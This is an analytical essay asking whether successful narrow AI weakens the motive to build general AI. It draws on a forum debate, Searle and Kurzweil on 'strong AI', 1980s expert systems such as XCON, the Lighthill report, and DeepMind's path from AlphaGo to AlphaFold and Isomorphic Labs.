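# Does Better Narrow AI Weaken the Motive to Build General AI?

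## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system with at least the range of human intellectual ability. Researchers disagree about what exactly would count as AGI, but several companies have made building it their stated goal. Most of the AI that people relied on in past decades is narrow, meaning that its makers built or trained each system for one task or field, such as predicting the shape a protein folds into or screening tissue samples for cancer. People can use general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, for many tasks without rebuilding them, but such a model need not be AGI.

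Some people expect the success of narrow systems to weaken the reasons for building AGI. A hospital that wants tissue samples screened needs a good screening program, not a machine that can also draft contracts. If narrow systems handle enough tasks this well, AGI would add little, perhaps too little to justify its cost or its dangers. Others expect the opposite. They think narrow products provide money and techniques that companies use to build general systems, and that each task a machine takes over raises the value of the tasks machines still cannot do.

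Both views appear in a short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many regular users worry about AI. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, announced a prize for work that would inform its assumptions about the future of AI (EA Forum, *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, 2022). Two of the fund's three propositions concerned when AGI would arrive. A forum user soon objected that this made AGI sound like an asteroid strike, when people will either build it or decide not to. The user added that task-specific AI was already useful, and asked why people should pursue AGI at all.

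One reader answered that the incentives to build AGI, economic and otherwise, are immense, and that although humanity could in principle choose not to build it, no single actor could make that choice for everyone. Heather Douglas, who argued the post's side in the comments, replied, "So what are the incentives for such a creation?" She did not accept that they were substantial. She argued that engineers can train a system for a task when they can tell success from failure, as they can with protein folding. But nobody has a list of all the cognitive tasks that interest human beings, and nobody can define success for some of them, such as ethics. It is therefore unclear what a buyer of AGI would be buying.

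The reader replied that generality reduces the need for data on each separate task, and that a developer could train a system on broad goals with a measurable result, such as raising a company's profit in a simulated environment. The reader also asked Douglas whether she meant that people should not build AGI, that they cannot, or that they will not because narrow AI will be far more useful. Douglas said that people could try but should not, and that she was testing whether the argument would encourage them not to. This understandably puzzled the reader, since people need no encouragement to ignore weak incentives. Douglas was partly describing a motive and partly trying to change it, and the two are easy to confuse. The question here is the descriptive one of whether progress in narrow AI leaves people with less reason to build AGI. Neither Douglas nor the reader put a figure on the incentives.

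### Minds, range and action

A "strong" AI has a mind, a "general" AI can do a wide range of tasks, and an "agent" acts on its own, but writers on AI often use these terms as if they meant the same thing.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) introduced the terms "weak" and "strong" AI for two views. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets psychologists state and test hypotheses precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally is a mind that understands things, and the program also explains how people understand them. Searle objected only to strong AI. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man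 ate the hamburger, the program would answer as a person would, although the story doesn't state this.

Searle then imagined himself locked in a room with a story and questions in Chinese, a language he does not know, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands back symbols. If the rules are good enough, his answers look just like those of a native speaker, but he understands none of it. Since he has everything the computer has, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

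The outcome of the debate over the Chinese room argument hardly matters to the demand for AGI, because customers pay for answers, and the room produces the same answers whether or not it understands them. The argument also doesn't depend on how many kinds of task a program can do. Schank's program was very narrow, yet its admirers claimed that it literally understood stories.

"Strong AI" nevertheless came to mean AGI, in good part because of the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. In a *Forbes* essay of August 2005, excerpted in the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he described strong AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. In a longer passage from the essay, which Mike Treder (2005) quotes in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, Kurzweil contrasted it not with weak AI but with "narrow" AI, which equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. He estimated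 that matching the functions of all the brain's regions would take about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and that this much computing power would cost $1,000 by around 2020. The remaining problem, in his view, was to find the right algorithms. Searle had argued that no program, on any hardware, would be enough for strong AI in his sense, but Kurzweil was using the term to describe what a machine can do.

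Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Kurzweil's "strong AI" meant nearly what they had in mind, but they disliked the term because Searle had already given it another meaning in philosophy, and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed to insult the people who had built programs like the chess machine Deep Blue. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned afterwards that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article. Goertzel has reservations about the word "general", because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and a funder can want somewhat more of it without wanting a fully general system.

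The remaining distinction is between a tool, which gives its output to a person who decides what to do with it, and an agent, which takes actions towards a goal itself. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was fairly general without being an agent. Its developers trained it only to predict the next word of a text, and it could then translate, correct spelling, write stories and play some chess, but it only returned text to the person who typed the request. Kurzweil's examples of narrow AI included programs that fly and land aircraft and programs that invest money automatically. An autopilot that lands a plane is an agent because it moves the controls without a pilot approving each movement, but it is narrow because it can only fly aircraft.

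People confuse range with action partly because the best-known proposals change both at once. For example, the researcher Eric Drexler has argued that AI will develop as a collection of services. *Book Review* (2019), a review of his *Reframing Superintelligence* on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes each service as just turning inputs into outputs within one domain. Drexler contrasts these services with a self-improving, general-purpose agent. This compares a narrow tool with a general agent, and leaves out general tools like GPT-3 and narrow agents like the autopilot. A business that wants software to act without supervision may be content with a narrow agent, and one that wants advice on everything may be content with a general tool. Neither is yet asking for AGI in the form that Drexler's critics fear.

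### The motive for generality, and who holds it

A funder of AI has a motive for generality when it expects the extra gain from a general system, compared with the best narrow systems available, to exceed the extra cost. Progress in narrow AI can affect this motive because it improves the systems on the other side of the comparison. A general system may be as useful as it was ten years ago and still be less worth paying for, because the alternatives have improved.

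Cost can favor either narrow or general AI. AISafety.info's *Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?* argues that making a separate narrow AI for every task would be extremely expensive and slow, whereas one general system can cover many tasks. Each narrow system has a fixed cost, which its builder may never recover if the task is rare. According to the page, general AI has the advantage only if developers have a design they can scale up without much trouble, and the general system must not lose too much skill at particular tasks or use too much extra computing power. If it does, separate narrow systems are the better choice. The page reports that DeepMind and OpenAI believe the conditions hold, which is evidence of why those companies act as they do, but weaker evidence that they are right.

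Customers, AI companies, investors and states want different things from AI. Customers mostly want a task done and do not care how. A company that sells AI may strongly prefer a general system, since it can sell one system in many markets. Investors buy a share in what the company might become. They can therefore back AGI despite a low chance of success if the potential return is large enough, even while every present customer is happy with something narrower. States care about their position relative to other states, and may pay for a general system mainly because a rival might get one first.

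Researchers' motives are harder to classify. One answer to the forum question *Do EA folks think that a path to zero AGI development is ...* notes that most researchers do not aim at AGI. They work on the next tractable problem in one of a thousand subfields, and only a few groups pursue general capability. A commenter on *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* adds that the founders of these groups started when AGI was nearly taboo and promised little profit. The commenter says many of them feared AGI and founded their companies hoping to make it safe, and that when the comment appeared, such believers were still driving AGI development more than financial incentives or rivalry between states were. If so, narrow products could do little to weaken the original motive, because it did not come from ordinary demand that they could satisfy.

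That seems plausible for the early years but less convincing for the present. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which argues against building AGI, describes AI as the core strategy of many of the world's largest companies, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year going into technologies that advance it. Sums like that require investors who expect a return, whatever the founders believe. But they don't measure the motive to build general AI, because much of what the money buys would also be useful for narrower products.

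### What narrow progress can do to the motive

The most obvious effect is substitution: the narrow system meets the demand that a general system would have met. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, a forum post, presents close to the strongest version of this idea. It proposes that many specialised AIs, each superhuman in its own field, could together yield enormous value without the danger of an uncontrollable AGI. The post concedes that they might never yield as much as a safe superintelligence would, and that developing all of them may be harder and more costly than developing one AGI that makes the further improvements itself. Although the post opposes AGI, its view on cost is close to that of AISafety.info. Neither source offers measurements. The weak point of substitution is that narrow systems have to be cheap enough to build in large numbers as well as good at their tasks.

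Progress in narrow AI can also raise the value of the work it leaves undone, an effect economists call complementarity. For example, a narrow system that makes protein structures easy to obtain lets a drug company start more projects, but for each one someone still has to choose the disease, design the experiments and run trials on patients. That remaining work becomes the bottleneck, the part that limits total output however easy the other parts become, so anything that can do it becomes more valuable. Economists use models of automation to estimate how much more valuable.

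When a narrow system leaves some tasks undone, people can do them, and perhaps another narrow system can too. Complementarity therefore strengthens the motive to build AGI only if those tasks are hard for narrow systems, for instance because they vary too much from case to case or because nobody can say in advance what a good result would be. If Douglas is right that narrow training works because the criteria of success are clear, narrow systems will take the well-defined tasks first and leave the ill-defined ones, for which a general system would be worth most. But she also doubted that anyone could train a general system to do those tasks, and much of the disagreement about incentives depends on whether she was right.

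Spillover mainly affects cost. Profits from narrow products can pay for general research, and the chips, methods and trained staff that a company assembles for one project make the next one cheaper. The profits do not make AGI more valuable, but they let a company act on a motive that it could not previously afford to pursue.

Spillover may even produce generality that nobody sought. AISafety.info suggests that developers who set out to build only narrow AIs might make a more general one by accident if they train a system with enough computing power on a task that requires a broad model of the world. Predicting the next fragment of a text looks like a narrow task of this kind, and it led to GPT-3. The post *Is generality just a bag of capabilities?* examines the view that generality simply results from scaling such systems up, which would make the question of whether to build it moot. The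 author doubts that the argument is so straightforward, because being able to do many things may differ from being able to generalise repeatedly to situations unlike the training data, and scaling might provide one without the other. Still, the possibility limits what substitution could achieve, because even if narrow systems removed every reason to want AGI, developers might arrive at something close to it while working on something else.

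A single product can have all three effects. A program that reads X-rays meets a hospital's need for X-ray readings. It also sends more patients, sooner, to the doctors who must decide on treatment, which makes help with those decisions more valuable. And it earns money that its maker may spend on a more general system. The cases, from the expert-systems companies of the 1980s to the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI, test which effect dominates. If substitution dominates, general research should lose its backers as narrow products succeed. If complementarity is stronger, buyers should pay for general systems to do the tasks that narrow products leave undone. Spillover should be visible in the accounts of general projects, as revenue from narrow products, or in their engineering, as methods reused from those products.

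## Expert systems and the retreat from general research, 1980 to 2005

Expert systems are the best historical case for substitution, the idea that successful narrow AI draws money and attention away from general research, but the timing weakens that case. In the 1980s companies and governments spent heavily on programs that each did one kind of specialist work, and by 2005 some of AI's most senior researchers were complaining that their field had given up on general intelligence. However, general research was in trouble before the first commercial expert system went into use, and it did not recover when the market for expert systems collapsed.

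### Rules and an inference engine

An expert system imitated a human specialist's decisions by applying rules the specialist had helped write. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built several of the first, including Dendral, which worked out the likely structure of a chemical compound from its formula and mass spectrum, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. The historian Thomas Haigh describes the method for building these systems in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change.

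The rules were separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that selected the relevant rules and drew conclusions from them. Mycin's engine contained nothing about medicine, so Feigenbaum's group could extract it as Emycin, an empty "shell" that an engineer could fill with rules from another field. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

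Nearly every account of expert systems in the 1980s mentioned XCON, also called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX computers to order. A typical one had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, with many restrictions on how they fit together. Someone had to turn each customer's requirements into a complete specification that the factory could build. According to a university teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program to do this, then invited John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University to write an AI system.

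XCON used forward chaining. It compared its rules with the current state of the order, carried out a rule whose conditions were met, and repeated this with the new state until the specification was complete. For example, one rule might add a controller if the order included a disk drive and no existing controller had room for it. The new controller would then meet the conditions of other rules, which would assign it a place in a cabinet and a cable of the right type. XCON used very little trial and error because the rules nearly always determined the next step.

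XCON's first release had 480 rules, and later versions had about 2,500. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. The teaching page puts the savings at $25 million a year, while DEC claimed that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year.

### Who paid, and for what

Other companies wanted savings like these. In *Implications for AI Research* (2026), Ted Senator gives a typical estimate of about $1 billion invested in expert systems in 1985 alone. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use, and Feigenbaum's *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988) has chapters on users as different as American Express and Du Pont. Some of the reported gains are hard to believe. In *AI memories*, a writer who followed the industry recalls a 1984 conference where a man from United Airlines said a flight-pricing system was earning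 the airline over $100 million a year. The writer assumed the man had misspoken, but others in the room took him seriously.

Governments spent money too, largely out of fear of one another. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build a new kind of computer that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States to present the project as an economic threat and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain started its Alvey programme and Europe started ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised Congress military applications, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. Haigh writes that the plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware.

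These public programmes were broader than anything DEC had bought. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the period, explicitly aimed at generality. Its leader, Doug Lenat, wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers, and he estimated that entering the first encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. The money came from an industrial consortium that the US government sponsored to counter Japan. Cyc is evidence against substitution, because the boom in narrow systems helped to pay for a general one, and the limits of those narrow systems made the need for it plain.

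### Why the market collapsed

The main technical weakness of expert systems was brittleness. A system gave unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of its field because it had no common sense and could not learn. A program with rules only for blood infections cannot recognise that a patient has a different illness, so it applies whichever of its rules match.

The systems were also expensive to maintain. Whenever products or procedures changed, somebody had to revise some rules without breaking others. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. If the systems saved $40 million a year, as DEC claimed, that was nearly $700,000 for each of those employees, so the systems probably paid for themselves. Few other companies had a task as large and repetitive as DEC's. Many had bought software to replace scarce experts, then found that they needed to hire AI specialists to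 run it when a shortage of those specialists had pushed up wages.

Senator adds that the problems expert systems solved were often only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed illnesses did not help doctors much, because diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day.

General products did badly in this market's software and well in its hardware. Shells, sold by companies such as Teknowledge and Intellicorp, could work in any field but were worth little until filled with knowledge of it. Acquiring that knowledge was the main cost, so customers wanted programs that already contained it. In hardware, several firms sold workstations designed for Lisp, the programming language of most AI research, but they lost to companies such as Sun, whose general-purpose workstations had far more customers and cost much less. Shells lacked this cost advantage because each new use still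 required expensive work.

At a meeting of AI researchers in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the author of XCON) warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", with start-ups failing and funders refusing anything connected with AI. Much of this happened. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing research towards high-performance numerical machines. Expert-systems companies shrank, were sold or closed, although database products such as Oracle's absorbed some of their methods.

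When the narrow systems failed, general research suffered along with them. If their success had kept money away from general research, some of that money should then have come back. None did, possibly because funders no longer trusted AI researchers, whatever they proposed to build.

### The complaints, and a new name

According to Senator, research funding in the years after the crash tended to favour specific problems, such as image understanding, language processing and planning, over more general approaches to AI. Some older researchers thought the field had lost its way. In *Routes to the Summit*, Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher who had worked on early robots, compared human-level AI to an unconquered mountain and included "detours" in his history of the climb. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), he proposed judging progress by the share of paid human work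 that machines could do, and urged researchers to build general systems that could be taught many jobs instead of writing a special program for each one.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that slow progress and the demand to exploit what researchers had already found had led many people to redefine AI in ways that excluded the human-level goal. Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory with McCarthy, told an audience at Boston University in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s".

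These complaints are evidence that general research had lost ground, but they are mixed evidence that commercial success was to blame. McCarthy named the pull of applications as only one of two causes. Minsky dated the decline to before the boom in expert systems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) doubts that researchers ever lost their ambition. He thinks human-level intelligence attracted most of them to the field for its first sixty years, and that they fell short because the goal is very hard.

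The term "AGI" came partly out of this dissatisfaction. Goertzel recalls that the provisional title of his book with Pennachin was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial because it implied that other researchers were not working on real AI. Mark Gubrud's use of "AGI" in 1997 had a different origin, since his subject was international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain and could do the work of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

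In a 2007 article, however, Goertzel called the amount of research on AGI distressingly small and attributed this mainly to AGI being harder than narrow AI, rather than to the rewards of narrow work. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Pei Wang writes that general-purpose systems had become "less taboo" by the mid-2000s, though they were still far from popular. The word "taboo" suggests that reputation mattered as well as money, and the reputation of general research had been badly damaged three decades earlier.

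### Had general research already failed?

In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which had to decide what to fund. The council published his survey with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill found respectable progress in two categories, practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought the results were poor in a third "bridge" category between them, which he called building robots but which also covered programs for general problem-solving and language.

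Lighthill's technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A general program has to search among possible combinations of facts or actions, and their number grows explosively as the problem gets larger. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. Programs avoided this problem only when programmers supplied detailed human knowledge of the subject, as they had for Dendral in chemistry. Lighthill called the evidence on specialised programs somewhat encouraging and the evidence on general-purpose programs "wholly discouraging".

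He also predicted that work tied to an application would gain prestige, while the bridge category would lose prestige and eventually funding if it kept failing. According to an overview published with the report, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Large-scale support returned through the Alvey programme, after a 1982 review of "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a category that included expert systems. Narrow systems therefore helped bring money back to British AI after general research had lost it.

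But Lighthill was not a neutral judge. Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), uses archival records to show that the council steered the supposedly independent survey, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), saying the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

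The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued in the same volume that Lighthill's bridge category was really basic research, and that the other two could hardly flourish without it. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* objected that Lighthill had left no room for AI's own scientific aim, the study of problem-solving apart from any application or any brain. Lighthill had praised a conventionally engineered automatic landing system that landed aircraft more reliably than people did. McCarthy answered that it worked because radio signals gave the plane's position and someone guaranteed that the runway was clear, and that landing on a dirt strip with potholes and perhaps cows on it would need AI. But he admitted that AI had been "only moderately successful", and that the inventors of several general schemes had made predictions that failed.

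Events in the United States suggest another cause. In 1973 Congress barred DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, because of Vietnam-era worries about the military's power over universities. The ban pushed the largest funder of American AI towards applications for reasons unrelated to the merits of narrow or general systems. The field as a whole still did not shrink. Haigh found that membership of the main American special-interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. But these figures include everyone interested in AI, so the field could have moved away from general work even as membership rose.

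General research lost favour in the early 1970s, before XCON went into use in 1980, so XCON's savings cannot explain the decline. Researchers had begun to turn from general reasoning methods to specialised knowledge because the general methods ran out of time and memory. Narrow success may still have made the loss of favour worse, since Lighthill compared general programs unfavourably with Dendral and the landing system. It may also have kept researchers on applications in the 1980s who would otherwise have returned to general problems. Measuring that effect would require annual funding figures for general and applied research, and evidence of whether applied grants replaced general ones or added to them. The histories by Haigh and Senator do not give this breakdown.

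The evidence from this period would be limited even with better accounts, also because general methods performed badly throughout it. Funders never had to choose between narrow and general systems that both worked. Their choices show that people will not pay indefinitely for general research without results, but are much weaker evidence of what people will do when general research begins to succeed.

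## DeepMind: a company founded to build AGI that became known for narrow systems

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated aim of building general intelligence, but its most famous programs played board games or predicted the shapes of proteins. DeepMind is a more useful case than the expert-systems industry because it pursued AGI and narrow systems with the same staff and money.

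### Looking for money in 2010

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. He was open about wanting to build AGI. DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis* lists a talk with "building AGI" in its title that he gave at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of machine intelligence.

At an event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis recalled that his plan to "solve intelligence" confused the venture capitalists he approached. Legg told TIME in 2023 that when he brought up AGI to see how people reacted, many found the idea "completely bonkers". *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (Tremendous, 2026), a post by an angel investor, argues that the refusals were more reasonable than they now look, since DeepMind had no product and no revenue.

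The first major investor to agree was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relays a *New York Times* report, describes how Hassabis got Thiel's attention at a party in Thiel's home. Hassabis talked about chess, particularly how the bishop and the knight have the same nominal value but very different strengths. The story doesn't explain why Thiel thought AGI was worth funding.

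Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given a good deal of money to work on the dangers of AI, invested through a fund that missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He gave these details in a comment correcting the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, which had implied that he was there from the start. Tallinn and Thiel also gave money to the institute that ran the Singularity Summit. They already took AGI seriously, so better narrow programs would probably not have changed their minds.

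### What Google bought

By the time of its sale, DeepMind had raised more than $50 million and had at least 50 staff, according to Silicon UK's *UK AI Firm DeepMind Bought By Google*. Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 but gave no price. The news agency AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited reports of $400 million to $500 million, while a later AFP story published by ETV Bharat, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026), gives $650 million. Even the highest figure is about a fifth of the $3.2 billion Google had just agreed to pay for Nest, a maker of thermostats and smoke alarms. Hassabis later said the agreement included an ethics board and a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology.

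Observers at the time saw Google's purchase of DeepMind as a move in search and robotics, not as a route to AGI. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, saw the purchase as a way to predict what people want before they search for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* counted it as Google's ninth robotics-related acquisition in little more than a year. The article also quotes DeepMind's website, where the company offered "general-purpose learning algorithms" and named simulations, e-commerce and games as the first commercial uses.

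These readings are compatible with DeepMind's aim, because a learning method can be general even if every system built with it is narrow. DeepMind had shown this with one algorithm that learned dozens of Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. But its researchers trained a new network for each game, and a network that had learned one game could not play the others. A company with many products might pay well for such a method even if it had no interest in AGI.

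### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2

The board game Go was a hard test for AI because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described in 1973. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo reduced the search with two neural networks, one that proposed promising moves and one that estimated who would win from a given position.

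DeepMind built a good deal of knowledge about Go into AlphaGo. The researchers first trained the move-proposing network to predict what strong human players had done in about 30 million positions. They also supplied hand-made descriptions of each position, such as how many empty points surrounded a group of stones. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and the researchers used the results of such games to train the second network. During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with a search through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

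AlphaZero, which DeepMind first described in 2017, learned without human games. Its developers gave it the rules, a way of representing the board, and a network that initially chose moves more or less at random. The program played against itself, searching ahead before each move. Because the search usually found a better move than the network had proposed, the researchers could train the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner. Each improvement in the network made later searches better. The same algorithm worked for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

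AlphaZero was therefore a more general method than AlphaGo, but the finished systems were hardly more general, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and the chess network could not play Go. Few paid jobs have the two things the method needed: exact rules, which let the program play millions of games without risk, and a clear result at the end of each game.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and protein structure prediction is the task of working out that shape from the order of the amino acids. The task has no opponent to play against, so AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind completed in 2020, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined. Its developers designed most of the system around what scientists knew about proteins.

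The program first searches databases for similar proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often works only with a matching change at the other. A large network then refines two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for the relation between every pair of amino acids. Its design encourages the relations to be geometrically consistent. For example, if the first amino acid is close to the second and the second is close to the third, the first and third cannot be far apart. A final network assigns each amino acid a position and orientation in space. The program feeds its result back through the system several times and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

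AlphaFold 2 used attention, as general-purpose models do, but not AlphaZero's self-play or search. Attention lets a network weigh each part of its input against the others, and it is the core of the transformer. Google researchers introduced the transformer for machine translation in 2017, and Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, uses it too. In this case, the spillover was mostly from broadly useful methods to a narrow system. DeepMind's programs also did not become steadily more general, since AlphaFold 2 contained far more knowledge of its subject than AlphaZero did.

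DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind assessment in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. CASP scores each prediction from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids lie close to their true positions, and its organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best group.

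### What the success did to demand

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the prediction problem. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* reports that DeepMind then put more than 200 million predicted structures in a public database, and that researchers have used them in work on a malaria vaccine and on hardier crops. A prediction takes minutes or hours and gives a starting point for experiments that might otherwise have taken months or years.

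AlphaFold met most of a need for structural biologists without their having to wait for AGI, but it mainly substituted for laboratory work. They had been paying for that work before AlphaFold, and had not been paying for AGI. AlphaFold might have weakened the motive of people who want AGI because it could cure diseases, since it delivered part of that benefit without AGI.

Many proteins change shape as they work. Moult told Randolph that predicting these changes, and how other molecules bind to proteins, is part of "a whole string" of problems that nobody has fully solved. So far biologists have mostly responded with more specialised models. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and possible drugs, and outside groups have reproduced and extended much of the work.

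In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined group released the first Gemini models that December. In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, most of the original authors had moved to other work inside the company, and nearly a quarter of the full-time ones had left. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

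Some of the AlphaFold researchers went to projects built on Gemini, but others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, so they did not all move from narrow work to general work. But Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said that after nine years of giving each project a concrete goal, "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind is also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. It made a similar change in competition mathematics, from the specialised AlphaProof to Gemini Deep Think.

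Complementarity may explain part of this, since a general-purpose assistant might help with the research that AlphaFold leaves to people. Moult offered a simpler explanation. DeepMind had chosen protein folding because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded, and after succeeding it asked, "What's the next mission?" On this account, narrow success freed skilled people for other projects but did not make AGI more valuable.

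Competition seems to have mattered more than either. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team and shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, spent his last months at Google working on AI coding tools. *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic* (Roy, Love and Metz) reports that Google had struggled to sell such tools to businesses while Anthropic and OpenAI gained momentum from theirs. Businesses can want coding tools without caring about AGI, but Google's rivals were meeting that demand with general-purpose models, and Google wanted to catch up.

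AlphaFold did not pay for any of this directly, because DeepMind gave its predictions away. DeepMind's 2019 accounts show a loss of £477 million, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Google could afford this because of its advertising business. AlphaFold probably helped DeepMind indirectly, by attracting researchers and giving Google a reason to be patient, but nobody has quantified those benefits.

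### Isomorphic Labs

AlphaFold did lead to a business. In 2021 Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs under Hassabis to design drugs with AI. According to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, the company had no outside investors until March 2025, when it raised $600 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. It raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026, and that November it announced a further $5 billion in a round led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The three rounds total $7.7 billion, some of it from Alphabet. According to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*, an earlier report valued the company at roughly $50 billion, a figure the company would not confirm.

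Drug companies have also paid Isomorphic. Eli Lilly gave it $45 million upfront in January 2024, with up to $1.7 billion to follow if the work succeeds, and Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have signed agreements with it too.

Isomorphic has few results to show for its funding. The company says its drug design system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to the proteins least similar to its training data, but nobody outside the company has replicated this. The Pharma Letter reported that no patient had yet received an Isomorphic drug. Hassabis first aimed to start clinical trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026 (ARY News, *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery*, 2026). In November 2026 he declined to give a new date. No regulator has approved an AI-designed drug from any company.

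Investors are therefore paying for what Isomorphic might become, much as DeepMind's first backers did. Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia said he was confident because the company had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into it. Investors in general-purpose models often give the same reason. Isomorphic is also becoming less narrow. Hassabis wants a platform that can produce "hundreds of drugs a year" across nearly all types of medicine, because a system that works for many drugs spreads its fixed cost over all of them. The economic argument for generality applies within a single field too, but there it supports building a system much less general than AGI.

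### Believers and ordinary investors

DeepMind may be a poor guide to how ordinary investors behave, because people who believed in AGI founded it, provided its early funding and ran it for 16 years. When Hassabis gave up daily control in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, he wrote that he had been "working towards AGI my whole life". He has also publicly defended the idea of general intelligence against the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Someone with that goal will treat AlphaFold as a step towards AGI however well it sells, so his persistence is weak evidence about people who only want a return.

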